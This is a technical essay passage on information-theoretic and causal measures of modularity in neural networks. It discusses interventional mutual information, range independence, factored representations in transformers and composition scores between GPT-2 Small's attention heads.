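To find out whether C uses B, researchers have to change B without changing the input. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this to putting dye in a river. Dye is useful because it isn't normally in the water, so any dye downstream must have come from where someone added it. In a network, random values that have nothing to do with the input can play a similar role:

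1. Run the network on the dataset and record B's activation on each input.
2. Run it again, but on each input replace B's activation with one recorded on a randomly chosen input.
3. Measure the mutual information between the inserted values and C's new activations.

B still takes its usual values with their usual frequencies, but they no longer depend on the current input. Let P(c | do(b)) be the distribution of C when B is forced to take the value b. The result is an interventional mutual information:

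I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P\*(c) ],

where the sum runs over all values b and c, and P\*(c) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)), summed over b, is C's overall distribution during the intervention.

For the ducks and shadows, this measure is 0 bits in both directions. It also distinguishes the two wirings of the arithmetic example. If C adds B to A, adding an independent 1, 2 or 3 to 3, 6 or 9 gives nine different sums, so C's output reveals the inserted value and the measure is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If C multiplies A by 4/3, the measure is 0 bits.

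The earlier precision problem remains when researchers intervene. If C added only a thousandth of B to A, the nine sums would still differ and the measure would still be 1.58 bits. So researchers still have to bin continuous activations or add noise to them. Ay and Polani defined the measure for variables with finitely many values and illustrated it with small networks of binary variables, so their examples avoid this problem.

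### Three wirings of one bit

The simplest cases use a fair input bit A and a part B that copies it. The last column of the table gives the interventional measure, calculated separately for each value of A and then averaged.

| Rule for C | Ordinary | Ordinary, given A | Interventional | Interventional, given A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C copies B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
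| C = A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The interventional measure distinguishes the first two rows, which ordinary mutual information can't do, but it fails in the third. If we replace B with a random bit, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit is, because A is random too. Once we know A, we can recover the inserted bit exactly from C. We therefore have to condition on the input, but only after breaking B's dependence on it.

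The XOR case also shows why the formula divides by P\*(c). In normal use A and B are equal, so C is always 0. During the intervention, C is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dividing by C's ordinary distribution would give an infinite result, because the ordinary probability that C is 1 is zero. A related measure from *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) subtracts C's average entropy after the intervention from its ordinary entropy. Here that gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, because forcing B to a value makes C less predictable.

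Ay and Polani also have a conditional version of their measure, which draws B from its distribution once A is set. Since B copies A, that distribution has only one value, so the measure is 0 in all three rows and doesn't match the last column. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) object to this result because the XOR gate couldn't output 0 for both values of A without its connection to B.

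Their alternative is to cut the connection from B to C and feed C an independent copy of B, which in practice means shuffling B's recorded values across samples. They then measure how far the cut changes the joint distribution of all the variables. In a deterministic network, this simplifies to the average over inputs of

−log₂ (probability that a random value of B leaves C's output unchanged).

This gives 0, 1 and 1 bits for the three rows, the same as the last column. But the two measures can differ a lot when activity is rare. Suppose A is 1 on a tenth of inputs, B copies A, and C is 1 only when both are 1. The conditional interventional measure is 0.05 bits, while Janzing and colleagues' measure is 0.33 bits. When A is 1, a random value of B would usually switch C off, and their measure gives this disruption more weight.

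### Which values should the intervention use?

B can also be drawn from a distribution other than its usual one. If B is active on 1% of inputs and C copies it, the usual distribution gives an interventional mutual information of 0.08 bits, although B controls C completely. If B is instead on half of the time, the measure is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between factual and potential influence. They prefer factual influence, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from limited data. Someone who wants to know whether a rarely used safety mechanism is separate from the rest of a network might prefer potential influence.

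Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured potential influence in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They set all the neurons in a layer to independent random values, with every value equally likely, and measured the mutual information between these values and the next layer. This quantity, called effective information, depends on the network but not on a dataset. They found that a larger weight isn't always a stronger causal connection, which weight-based criteria don't account for. For a single sigmoid neuron, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7. Larger weights push most outputs to one extreme, so changes in the input make less difference.

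Measuring effective information takes a lot of computation even for tiny networks. Mattsson and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 × 5 pixels, kept only five of the ten digits, and used layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. Each measurement still took 10 million random samples, and they warn that wider layers may need many more.

Both kinds of intervention can put a network in states that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable when researchers combine coordinates from different inputs. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. With enough patches, this will happen for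 any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

The divergence used earlier to define total correlation also measures the size of this problem. Shuffling B replaces the joint distribution of B and A with the product of their separate distributions, and the divergence between the two is I(A; B). The intervention therefore creates less natural states when B depends strongly on the rest of the network, but that dependence is also why the intervention is necessary.

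Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from normal activity, which later layers ignore, from harmful ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. An example from Ay and Polani shows how dormant behaviour can change the measured influence of one part on another. In two networks, X and Y both copy the same random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first network, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X only if X and Y agree, and otherwise takes a random value. Since X and Y always agree in normal use, the two networks behave identically. But when the experimenter sets X and Y independently, the information flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first network and only 0.31 bits in the second. Training on ordinary data does not select for sensible behaviour in these unseen states, so part of the measured influence may be an accident.

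If B has several neurons, researchers must also decide whether to shuffle them together. Suppose B is two neurons that both copy A, and C is their XOR. Shuffling them together keeps them equal, so C stays at 0 and the measure is 0 bits. Janzing and colleagues instead feed each connection an independently drawn value, which gives 1 bit. For a partition, shuffling them together seems more suitable, because it treats the module as one variable and only puts it in states it actually takes.

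Replacement values also matter in practice. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only one circuit of a transformer and replaced everything else. This preserved 33% of predictions when the replacement values were zeros, but only 3% when they came from other inputs.

### How expensive is the search?

With ordinary mutual information, one set of recordings is enough to score every partition, which is a large practical advantage. N units can be split into two modules in 2^(N−1) − 1 ways, but *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (Hidaka and Oizumi, 2017) gives an algorithm that finds the exact best split in time proportional to N³. The algorithm works because mutual information is submodular, which means that adding a unit to a small group raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one.

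With 40 units and a Gaussian formula for the entropies, their search took about 1 second, while they estimated that checking every split would take 123 days. With 1,000 units, the search took 2.7 hours. The time to split N units into k modules grows like N^(3(k−1)), so it rises steeply with each added module.

The proof uses the entropies of a single joint distribution. Each intervention creates a different distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to the interventional measure. The algorithm might still work well as an approximation. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tested it on two measures that aren't submodular, and it found the best split almost every time. But those measures were based on passive observation. Kitazono and colleagues didn't use interventions because they require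 complete knowledge of how a system responds to every possible disturbance. Researchers usually can't get that knowledge for a brain, but they can for an artificial network because they can run it in any state.

Forty units can be split in two in about 550 billion ways, so trying each split on 10,000 inputs would still take more than 5 quadrillion runs of the network. Information can also flow both ways between modules that span several layers, and it isn't obvious how to combine the two directions into one score.

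One way to reduce the computation is to measure dependence without information theory. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) disables one transformer layer at a time by replacing its output with its input. It then measures the change in the vector that each later layer adds to the residual stream, relative to that vector's normal length. In a model with 30 layers, disabling each of the first 29 in turn covers all 435 pairs of layers. This method avoids estimating probabilities, but it tests only whole layers, and a large change in a vector may carry little information.

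Another way is to find promising splits with an observational score that takes little compute, then test only those splits with interventions. This works only if the score predicts the interventions' effects. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested a version of this on networks trained with biased data. For each neuron, they measured how much information it carried about a protected attribute, such as race or gender. They conditioned on whichever set of other neurons in the layer made this number largest, so that they would also catch dependence like that in the XOR example. They then scored each outgoing connection by multiplying this number by the size of the connection's weight. Removing connections with higher scores reduced the bias in the network's output more.

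This is encouraging, although they measured information about a known label, while a search for modules requires knowing what unlabelled parts pass to one another. Venkatesh and colleagues also give two counterexamples. A neuron can carry a lot of information about the attribute but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. A neuron can also carry no information about the attribute but control whether another neuron passes that information on. Removing the controlling neuron then changes the bias, although its observational score is zero.

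## Do networks separate exactly what is independent in their data?

Criteria based on total correlation or mutual information find the right modules only if training puts independent variables in separate parts of the network and dependent variables in a shared part. Researchers can test this assumption on data with known source variables, which are the underlying factors that vary in the data, such as an object's identity or position. In most of the experiments below, independent variables ended up in separate parts, but so did many dependent ones.

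### The energy cost of mixing

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. It encodes a list of source variables s in neurons with activations z, and must be able to reconstruct s perfectly:

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0.

They looked for the network that does this with the least energy, defined as the average squared activation plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The constraints come from biology, where firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Machine learning has close counterparts in ReLUs and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They asked whether each neuron in the lowest-energy network depends on only one source variable.

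Suppose s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons can output s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, since 1 is the smallest constant that keeps either from going negative. A mixed neuron outputs s₁ + s₂ + b. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for the average over the dataset, the average squared activations are

separate: ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + 1² + 1²

mixed: ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + b².

Mixing is therefore better when b² is below 2. If some input puts both variables at −1, the mixed neuron needs b = 2, so b² is 4 and separate neurons are better. If the two minima never coincide and the lowest sum is −1.2, then b = 1.2 is enough, so b² is 1.44 and mixing is better. The switch happens when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

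One mixed neuron can't carry two variables, but a pair can, with outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, plus a constant each. If the lowest difference equals the lowest sum, the pair's squared constants also add up to 4 in the first case and 1.44 in the second. The pair is a 45-degree rotation of the separate neurons, so its weights incur the same penalty, and λ doesn't affect which option has the lower total penalty.

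The full theorem covers any number of variables, including correlated ones. Each input can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its source variables. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. The optimal network keeps the variables separate exactly when the hull encloses a particular ellipse, which depends only on each variable's lowest value and on the correlations. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The full square encloses it, but the line s₁ + s₂ = −1.2 passes 0.85 from the centre, so cutting off the corner there leaves part of the circle outside the hull.

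The most efficient network therefore always separates two variables if their extreme values occur in every combination. Dorrell and colleagues call two variables range-independent when the value of one doesn't restrict the values the other can take, even if some combinations are more common than others. Independent variables are always range-independent, but many dependent variables are too.

The table applies this to four distributions on the same square. The costs are the squared constants for the rotated pair and for separate neurons.

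| Distribution of (s₁, s₂) | Mutual information | Cost if mixed | Cost if separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| uniform over the whole square | 0 bits | 4 | 2 |
| only the four corners, with s₁ = s₂ on 90% of inputs | 0.53 bits | 4 | 2 |
| uniform over the square, with all four corners cut off as above | 0.33 bits | 1.44 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | 1 bit | 1 | 2 |

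The second row is the earlier example of ducks and shadows, rescaled. This kind of network would keep those two variables in separate neurons but mix the variables in the third row, even though the third-row variables share less information. No threshold on mutual information therefore gives the right answer for both rows.

Range independence also determines whether an analyst can remove the dependence by reweighting the data. Giving photographs with only a duck or only a shadow nine times the weight of the others makes ducks and shadows independent. If one combination never occurred, no reweighting could make them independent.

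### Cutting corners off the data

Dorrell and colleagues tested the theorem on two datasets that differed by a single point. With the point included, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron encoded one variable, but without it, some neurons encoded a mix of variables. They then generated many datasets and measured the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest source variable's axis. The theorem correctly predicted which datasets would give a zero angle, whereas the total correlation of the source variables was a poor predictor.

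In a more extreme case, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, under the same constraints, to produce two cosine waves. The waves cos 2t and cos 3t trace a closed curve when plotted against each other, so their mutual information is infinite. The theory still favours separate neurons for them because the curve reaches far enough into the corners. It favours mixing cos t with cos 2t because cos 2t is at its highest whenever cos t is at its lowest. They proved that waves mix when one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other and separate when the ratio of the frequencies is irrational. For other ratios, such as 3:2, they have simulations and a partial proof.

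Dorrell and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons on 9 × 9 images in which a single pixel was on. The network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The 81 combinations form a square table. They made the two variables dependent by removing combinations from one corner of the table, removing combinations along the diagonals, or repeating some combinations. For the same amount of dependence, removing the corner caused much more mixing than the other changes. The pattern was similar in a nonlinear autoencoder with three source variables and in an image model with six.

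The theory only roughly predicts how these networks behave. Removing just the corner point of the what-where table didn't cause mixing, but removing more points did. This is plausible for a trained network, since one rare input contributes little to the average loss.

Independence alone doesn't guarantee that single neurons will specialise. Without ReLUs and energy penalties, neurons in the what-where network responded to both variables even when these were independent. Networks with such mixed neurons might still keep the variables in separate subspaces, as the rotated pair does.

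Dorrell and colleagues used range independence to explain two conflicting studies of grid cells, brain cells that track an animal's location. When experimenters introduced rewards, the cells in one study still encoded only location, while those in the other also responded to rewards. Reward and location were dependent in both studies, but only the second made some combinations of them impossible. In simulations, networks kept reward and location separate as long as a share of the rooms in the training data had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them once every room had its reward in one of two fixed places.

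### Measuring separation when variables are dependent

To run these comparisons, Dorrell and colleagues needed a measure of modularity that dependence in the data doesn't distort. A neuron that copies "duck" shares 1 bit with ducks but also 0.53 bits with shadows, so it looks partly mixed. Their measure, conditional information-theoretic modularity (CInfoM), asks instead how much a neuron reveals about each source variable once all the others are known:

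Cᵢ = I(neuron; sᵢ | other sources) / H(sᵢ | other sources).

For each neuron, they divide the largest Cᵢ by the sum of all of them. They average the result over neurons and rescale it so that 1 means each neuron is informative about only one variable and 0 means each is equally informative about all of them. Once the shadow is known, the duck neuron removes all remaining uncertainty about the duck, so its first value is 0.47/0.47 = 1. Once the duck is known, the neuron gives no information about the shadow, so its second value is 0. Its score is therefore 1, whereas the same calculation with ordinary mutual information would give 0.31.

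CInfoM can't help discover modules in an unfamiliar network because it requires a complete list of source variables. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each neuron encoded one object. When they left the third object out of their list of sources, the neurons that encoded it appeared to respond to both of the others.

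### Hidden factors in a transformer's data

*Transformers learn factored representations* examines subspaces of the residual stream instead of individual neurons. The training data come from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The model receives only these tokens, with nothing to mark them as combinations.

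To predict the next token, the model has to infer the current state of each process from the tokens so far. A belief about a process with three states takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Two of the five processes are more unusual, but beliefs about them also take two numbers. Five separate beliefs therefore need 10 dimensions. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of states, so with 3⁵ = 243 combinations it needs 242 dimensions.

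Separate beliefs are enough only if the states are independent given the tokens so far. Suppose two processes are each in state A or B. If the states are independent and the probabilities of A are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of any combination is a product, such as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for both being in A. But suppose the tokens imply that the states match, with A and B equally likely. Each process then has a 0.5 probability of being in A, as it would if all four combinations were equally likely, so the separate beliefs lose the information that the states match.

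The paper calls processes conditionally independent if an observer who sees the next token can update the belief about each process without consulting the beliefs about the others. Formally, each token x updates the joint belief through a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, followed by rescaling, and this matrix has to be a tensor product:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾.

Each Tₙ⁽ˣ⁾ acts only on process n, so beliefs that start out independent stay independent, and the total correlation between the hidden states is zero in every context. Total correlation between activations measures how beliefs vary together from one context to the next, so it can be large even when the hidden states' total correlation is always zero.

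With five fully independent processes, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained model's residual stream, down from about 100 before training. By the same measure, separate beliefs about each process would need 10 dimensions, and a joint belief about all five would need 135. The main model had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, but the combined subspace had 12. Exactly orthogonal subspaces would have given equal numbers, so these overlapped slightly.

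The researchers then arranged the processes in a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on symbols emitted earlier in the chain. The token reveals those symbols, so the processes are still conditionally independent, although their states are now correlated. The model again used about 10 dimensions. This is a problem for statistical criteria such as neighbor distance minimization, which might merge subspaces that the model keeps apart.

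### Separation at the expense of prediction

The paper's broader claim, the factored world hypothesis, is that transformers are biased towards separate orthogonal subspaces even when a joint representation would predict better. To test it, the researchers gave each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. The model can't distinguish genuine tokens, which are informative about all five processes, from random ones, which are informative about none. This uncertainty makes the beliefs about the processes depend on each other, so the best predictions now require a joint representation.

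At every noise level, from ε = 0.001 to 0.5, the models first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed near 10. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions, and their predictions improved. Even at ε = 0.5, the final pattern of variance looked more like the one expected from separate beliefs than from a joint belief.

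The paper interprets this as a preference for separation. A simpler explanation may be that separate beliefs give most of the achievable improvement in prediction, and gradient descent tends to make large improvements first. Either way, someone who examined a model early in training would find modules that don't quite match the structure of its data.

Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the effect. A small one used about 10 dimensions and one twice as wide used about 16, both far fewer than a joint belief would need. None of the transformers in these experiments used weight decay, so penalties like those in Dorrell and colleagues' networks don't seem necessary for separate subspaces, even if they help single neurons specialise.

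### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, conventional training tends to split one concept into several redundant mechanisms (fracture) and to make behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement).

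Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The pixels are the only possible inputs, so an image can show any neuron's activation on every input. The comparison networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved such pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues took a skull from the site, converted its network into standard layers, randomised the weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

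The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal images differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and later layers build on it. The trained network's internal images are irregular, and symmetry appears only at its output layer. Changing single weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or closed an eye, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole skull. Pictures of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

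Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network is well organised in some rotated basis, like the neurons with activations p + q and p − q. Redrawing the activations along their principal components made them only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of basis, and the trained network's skull image still lost its shape. Networks with only ReLU neurons were fractured too.

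This is good evidence that low error doesn't guarantee an orderly network, but weaker evidence about statistical independence. The width of the skull's mouth never varies in the training data, so it has an entropy of 0 bits, and nothing in the data would lead the network to keep it separate from the eyes. People see the mouth as a separate part because they have seen many faces. The network's lack of symmetry is harder to explain this way, because the symmetry is present in the data and the network could have used it.

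Later work suggests that gradient descent doesn't have to end this way. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed much clearer symmetry. Three standard pruning methods didn't achieve this with the same number of weights, and the results were good only within a narrow range of depths. The researchers scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. This score measures robustness more than separation, since a weight with no effect would pass.

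In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. Its internal images of the butterfly became much more regular. The same method helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. In the median run, the transformer generalised to new problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. But regular activations can still mix variables, so the result is stronger evidence against fracture than against entanglement.

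How a network reaches its solution may also matter. In the skull's evolutionary history, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this order explains the tidy result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures. Most changes to single weights in the resulting skull network still produced skulls, but no weights neatly controlled the eyes or the mouth.

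### What can toy networks show about large models?

Small synthetic experiments can refute the rule that networks separate exactly the variables that are independent in their data. In these experiments, dependent variables often end up in separate neurons or subspaces, so a boundary can be correct without a low dependence score. Because the source variables are known, the experiments can also isolate causes, for instance by removing one corner of the data and leaving the rest unchanged. They can't show how often a language model separates dependent variables, because nobody has a list of the source variables behind ordinary text.

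Range independence is also hard to check in realistic data. If two independent variables each take an extreme value on one input in 10,000, both do so on about one in 100 million, so a dataset of 10 million inputs will probably lack that combination. Under the exact theory, the combination would count as missing, but the what-where experiments suggest that trained networks respond less sharply. The theory also assumes that activations can't be negative, but those in the residual stream can be.

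In the transformer experiments, five processes needed only 10 of at least 120 dimensions, and each token carried a symbol from every process. A language model has to track far more variables, most of which are irrelevant to any given sentence. The paper argues that large models are under even more pressure to separate variables, because a joint belief about all of them would be impossibly large. This makes full joint beliefs implausible, but a model could still represent some groups of variables jointly and others separately.

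Kumar and colleagues' networks have the opposite limitation, since each one learned a single picture. The researchers suggest that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry, but leave that experiment to future work. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but the failure could also come from one shared mechanism that handles some words badly.

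They also cite studies of models' internals, which found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics instead of one general procedure. This is more direct evidence of fracture, although it concerns only one kind of task. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with the animals, but Kumar and colleagues point out that we can't tell from correct answers whether it has a single mechanism for addition or just more heuristics that cover more cases.

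## What does the shared residual stream do to module boundaries?

The transformer with five hidden processes kept them in nearly orthogonal subspaces, but nothing in the architecture forces a model to do that. All the heads and MLPs share one residual stream, and a later head receives only the total, without a record of which component wrote what. The head's weights determine which directions of the total it reads. Components can only add to the stream, so what the first layer wrote is still there at the thirtieth unless a component in between wrote its negative. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* describes a few strong features that persist through the model this way and identifies the layers that write or erase them.

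### Dependence without computation

Suppose a layer adds nothing. The stream after it, x′, equals the stream before it, x, so

I(x; x′) = H(x) + H(x′) − H(x, x′) = H(x).

This is the highest value possible, and for continuous activations it is infinite. A statistical criterion would put the two streams in the same module, although the layer between them computed nothing.

A layer that writes to the residual stream lowers the dependence between the stream's values before and after it. Suppose each dimension of the stream is a sum of L independent Gaussian writes with equal variance, and the next layer adds one more. The squared correlation between the values before and after is L/(L + 1), so their mutual information is ½ log₂(L + 1) bits. That is 0.5 bits when L = 1 and 3 bits when L = 63, even though the new layer writes the same amount in both cases. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found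 in *Transformer Dynamics* that individual units of the stream show strong continuity across layers. A running sum would produce much of that continuity by itself, so the continuity is weak evidence that a unit keeps the same function from layer to layer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing what the layers write, x′ − x, instead of the streams. The writes can still be dependent, because every component at a position reads from the same sum.

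### Two signals at 60 degrees

Sharing a stream also makes it hard to find the right subspaces. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian signals with variance 1. One component writes s₁ along the unit vector u₁ = (1, 0). Another writes s₂ along u₂ = (½, √3/2), which is 60 degrees away. The stream contains

x = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ = (s₁ + ½s₂, (√3/2)s₂).

Suppose we split this plane along u₁ and its perpendicular. The two coordinates have variances of 1.25 and 0.75 and a covariance of √3/4, so their squared correlation is (3/16) / (1.25 × 0.75) = 0.2. Their mutual information is −½ log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.16 bits. The coordinates share information even though the signals are independent, because s₂ appears in both.

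Now rotate the axes by 30 degrees, so that they bisect the angles between the two writing directions. The new coordinates are

y₁ = (√3/2)(s₁ + s₂) and y₂ = ½(s₂ − s₁).

The covariance of the two coordinates is proportional to the variance of s₂ minus the variance of s₁, which is 0. Because the signals are Gaussian, the coordinates are independent and share 0 bits. This split is wrong, because each coordinate mixes both signals equally, yet it gets a perfect score. The split that scored worse, at 0.16 bits, had one coordinate that contained only s₂.

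The problem remains even when the writers are more nearly orthogonal. If the angle between them is φ, the split along u₁ and its perpendicular scores ½ log₂(1 + cos² φ). Two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.036, which gives 0.001 bits. That split is almost exactly right, but the bisectors still score lower, at 0. Unequal variances help more. If s₁ had four times the variance of s₂ in the 60-degree example, one of the zero-bit axes would lie only 7 degrees from u₁.

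If the signals aren't Gaussian, the coordinates along the bisectors, y₁ and y₂, can be dependent. Suppose each signal is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then y₂ is 0 whenever y₁ isn't, and the two share 1 bit of information. No other rotation does better, and at most angles the coordinates share 2 bits because either one is enough to identify both signals. Rotated axes are always perpendicular, so they can line up with at most one of two writers that are 60 degrees apart.

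Recovering both signals requires reading along directions that aren't perpendicular. In this example, x₁ − x₂/√3 gives s₁ and 2x₂/√3 gives s₂. Independent component analysis can find such directions if the signals are non-Gaussian. Liu and Han therefore use one map to read components and another to write them back.

A later layer can learn those reading directions too, so overlapping writes need not be a problem for the network, but they are a problem for a researcher who patches one coordinate. Suppose we replace x₂, which contains only s₂, with its value on another input, where the second signal was s₂′. A component that reads s₁ now receives s₁ + ½(s₂ − s₂′), so the patch has corrupted its reading of s₁.

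### How much do components share?

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and each writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. These subspaces have 9,216 dimensions in total, but the stream has only 768, so the heads have to overlap. Researchers measure the overlap of two subspaces by finding the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The angles within these pairs are called principal angles. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the stream, the squared cosines add up to 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 on average, out of a possible 64.

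In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured this overlap in a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional stream. They trained it on addition modulo 97 to study grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data. The table shows the mean cosine of the principal angles between 11-dimensional subspaces.

| Subspaces | Mean cosine |
| --- | --- |
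| Attention writes, MLP reads | 0.923 |
| MLP writes, output layer reads | 0.885 |
| MLP reads, MLP writes | 0.330 |
| Two random subspaces | 0.248 |

The MLP reads almost exactly the directions that attention writes to, then writes its output to different directions. Splitting this stream into subspaces would therefore group attention's output with the MLP's input. Their overlap was about as high (0.839 to 0.947) in networks that memorised the data and never generalised, so it doesn't indicate a well-organised solution. It is also less surprising in a one-layer model, where few components can read attention's output.

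For larger models, most studies start from the composition score, which Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R is the matrix through which another reads, the score is

‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer can write.

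Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated this score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from the score expected by chance, compared with about 5% in untrained models. Many scored below chance. For what GPT-2 Small's heads read to compute their keys (the vectors that determine which tokens receive attention), 55% of pairs scored above chance and 34% below. Below-chance pairs appeared later in training than above-chance ones, so the models seem to learn to keep some heads from reading what others write.

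A squared score below chance helps little in finding modules, because the score expected by chance in GPT-2 Small is only 1/768. Falling below that removes very little overlap, even if the difference is statistically significant.

The strong connections are more informative. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2's heads and grouped the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads included all five induction heads, which help the model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages reduced the model's ability to copy repeated random text by 94.7%. Doing the same to random groups with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by a median of 1.9%.

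This comparison makes the community look somewhat better than it should, because random groups rarely contain many induction heads. Fixing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, so the other 25 clearly matter. A stricter test of the boundary would compare the community with a group made up of the same five heads and 25 random ones.

Individual neurons whose weights align also tend to have correlated activations. In GPT-2 Small, 78,861 pairs of neurons had an absolute cosine of at least 0.23 between one neuron's writing direction and the other's reading direction, when essentially none would be expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

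Heads are harder to compare because each uses many directions with different strengths. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. They instead add up the squared cosines of the principal angles, which gives every direction equal weight. The two measures ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Two reasonable measures of overlap therefore disagree about which pairs of heads are most closely connected, and those pairs matter most for drawing boundaries.

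### Narrow channels and shared directions

Two heads may need to share only a tiny part of what they read and write. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the earlier sentence about Mary and John, in which inhibition heads stop a later "mover" head from copying the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues knew that these heads interact, but the heads' composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

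They then used singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 components, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction. One component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average. For most of the inhibition heads, deleting the highest-scoring component lowered the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. Rescaling one component could switch which name the model avoided, depending on whether that name came first or second.

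These channels have one or two dimensions, so they carry the kind of short summary that near-decomposability requires. Merullo and colleagues found such channels for the information that heads use in their queries and values, but not in their keys. Wang did recover the known key connection from an earlier head to the induction heads, so that connection may use more than two dimensions.

Alignment alone doesn't show that a channel is in use. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that packing many features into a low-dimensional residual stream creates large effective weights between components that never interact on real data.

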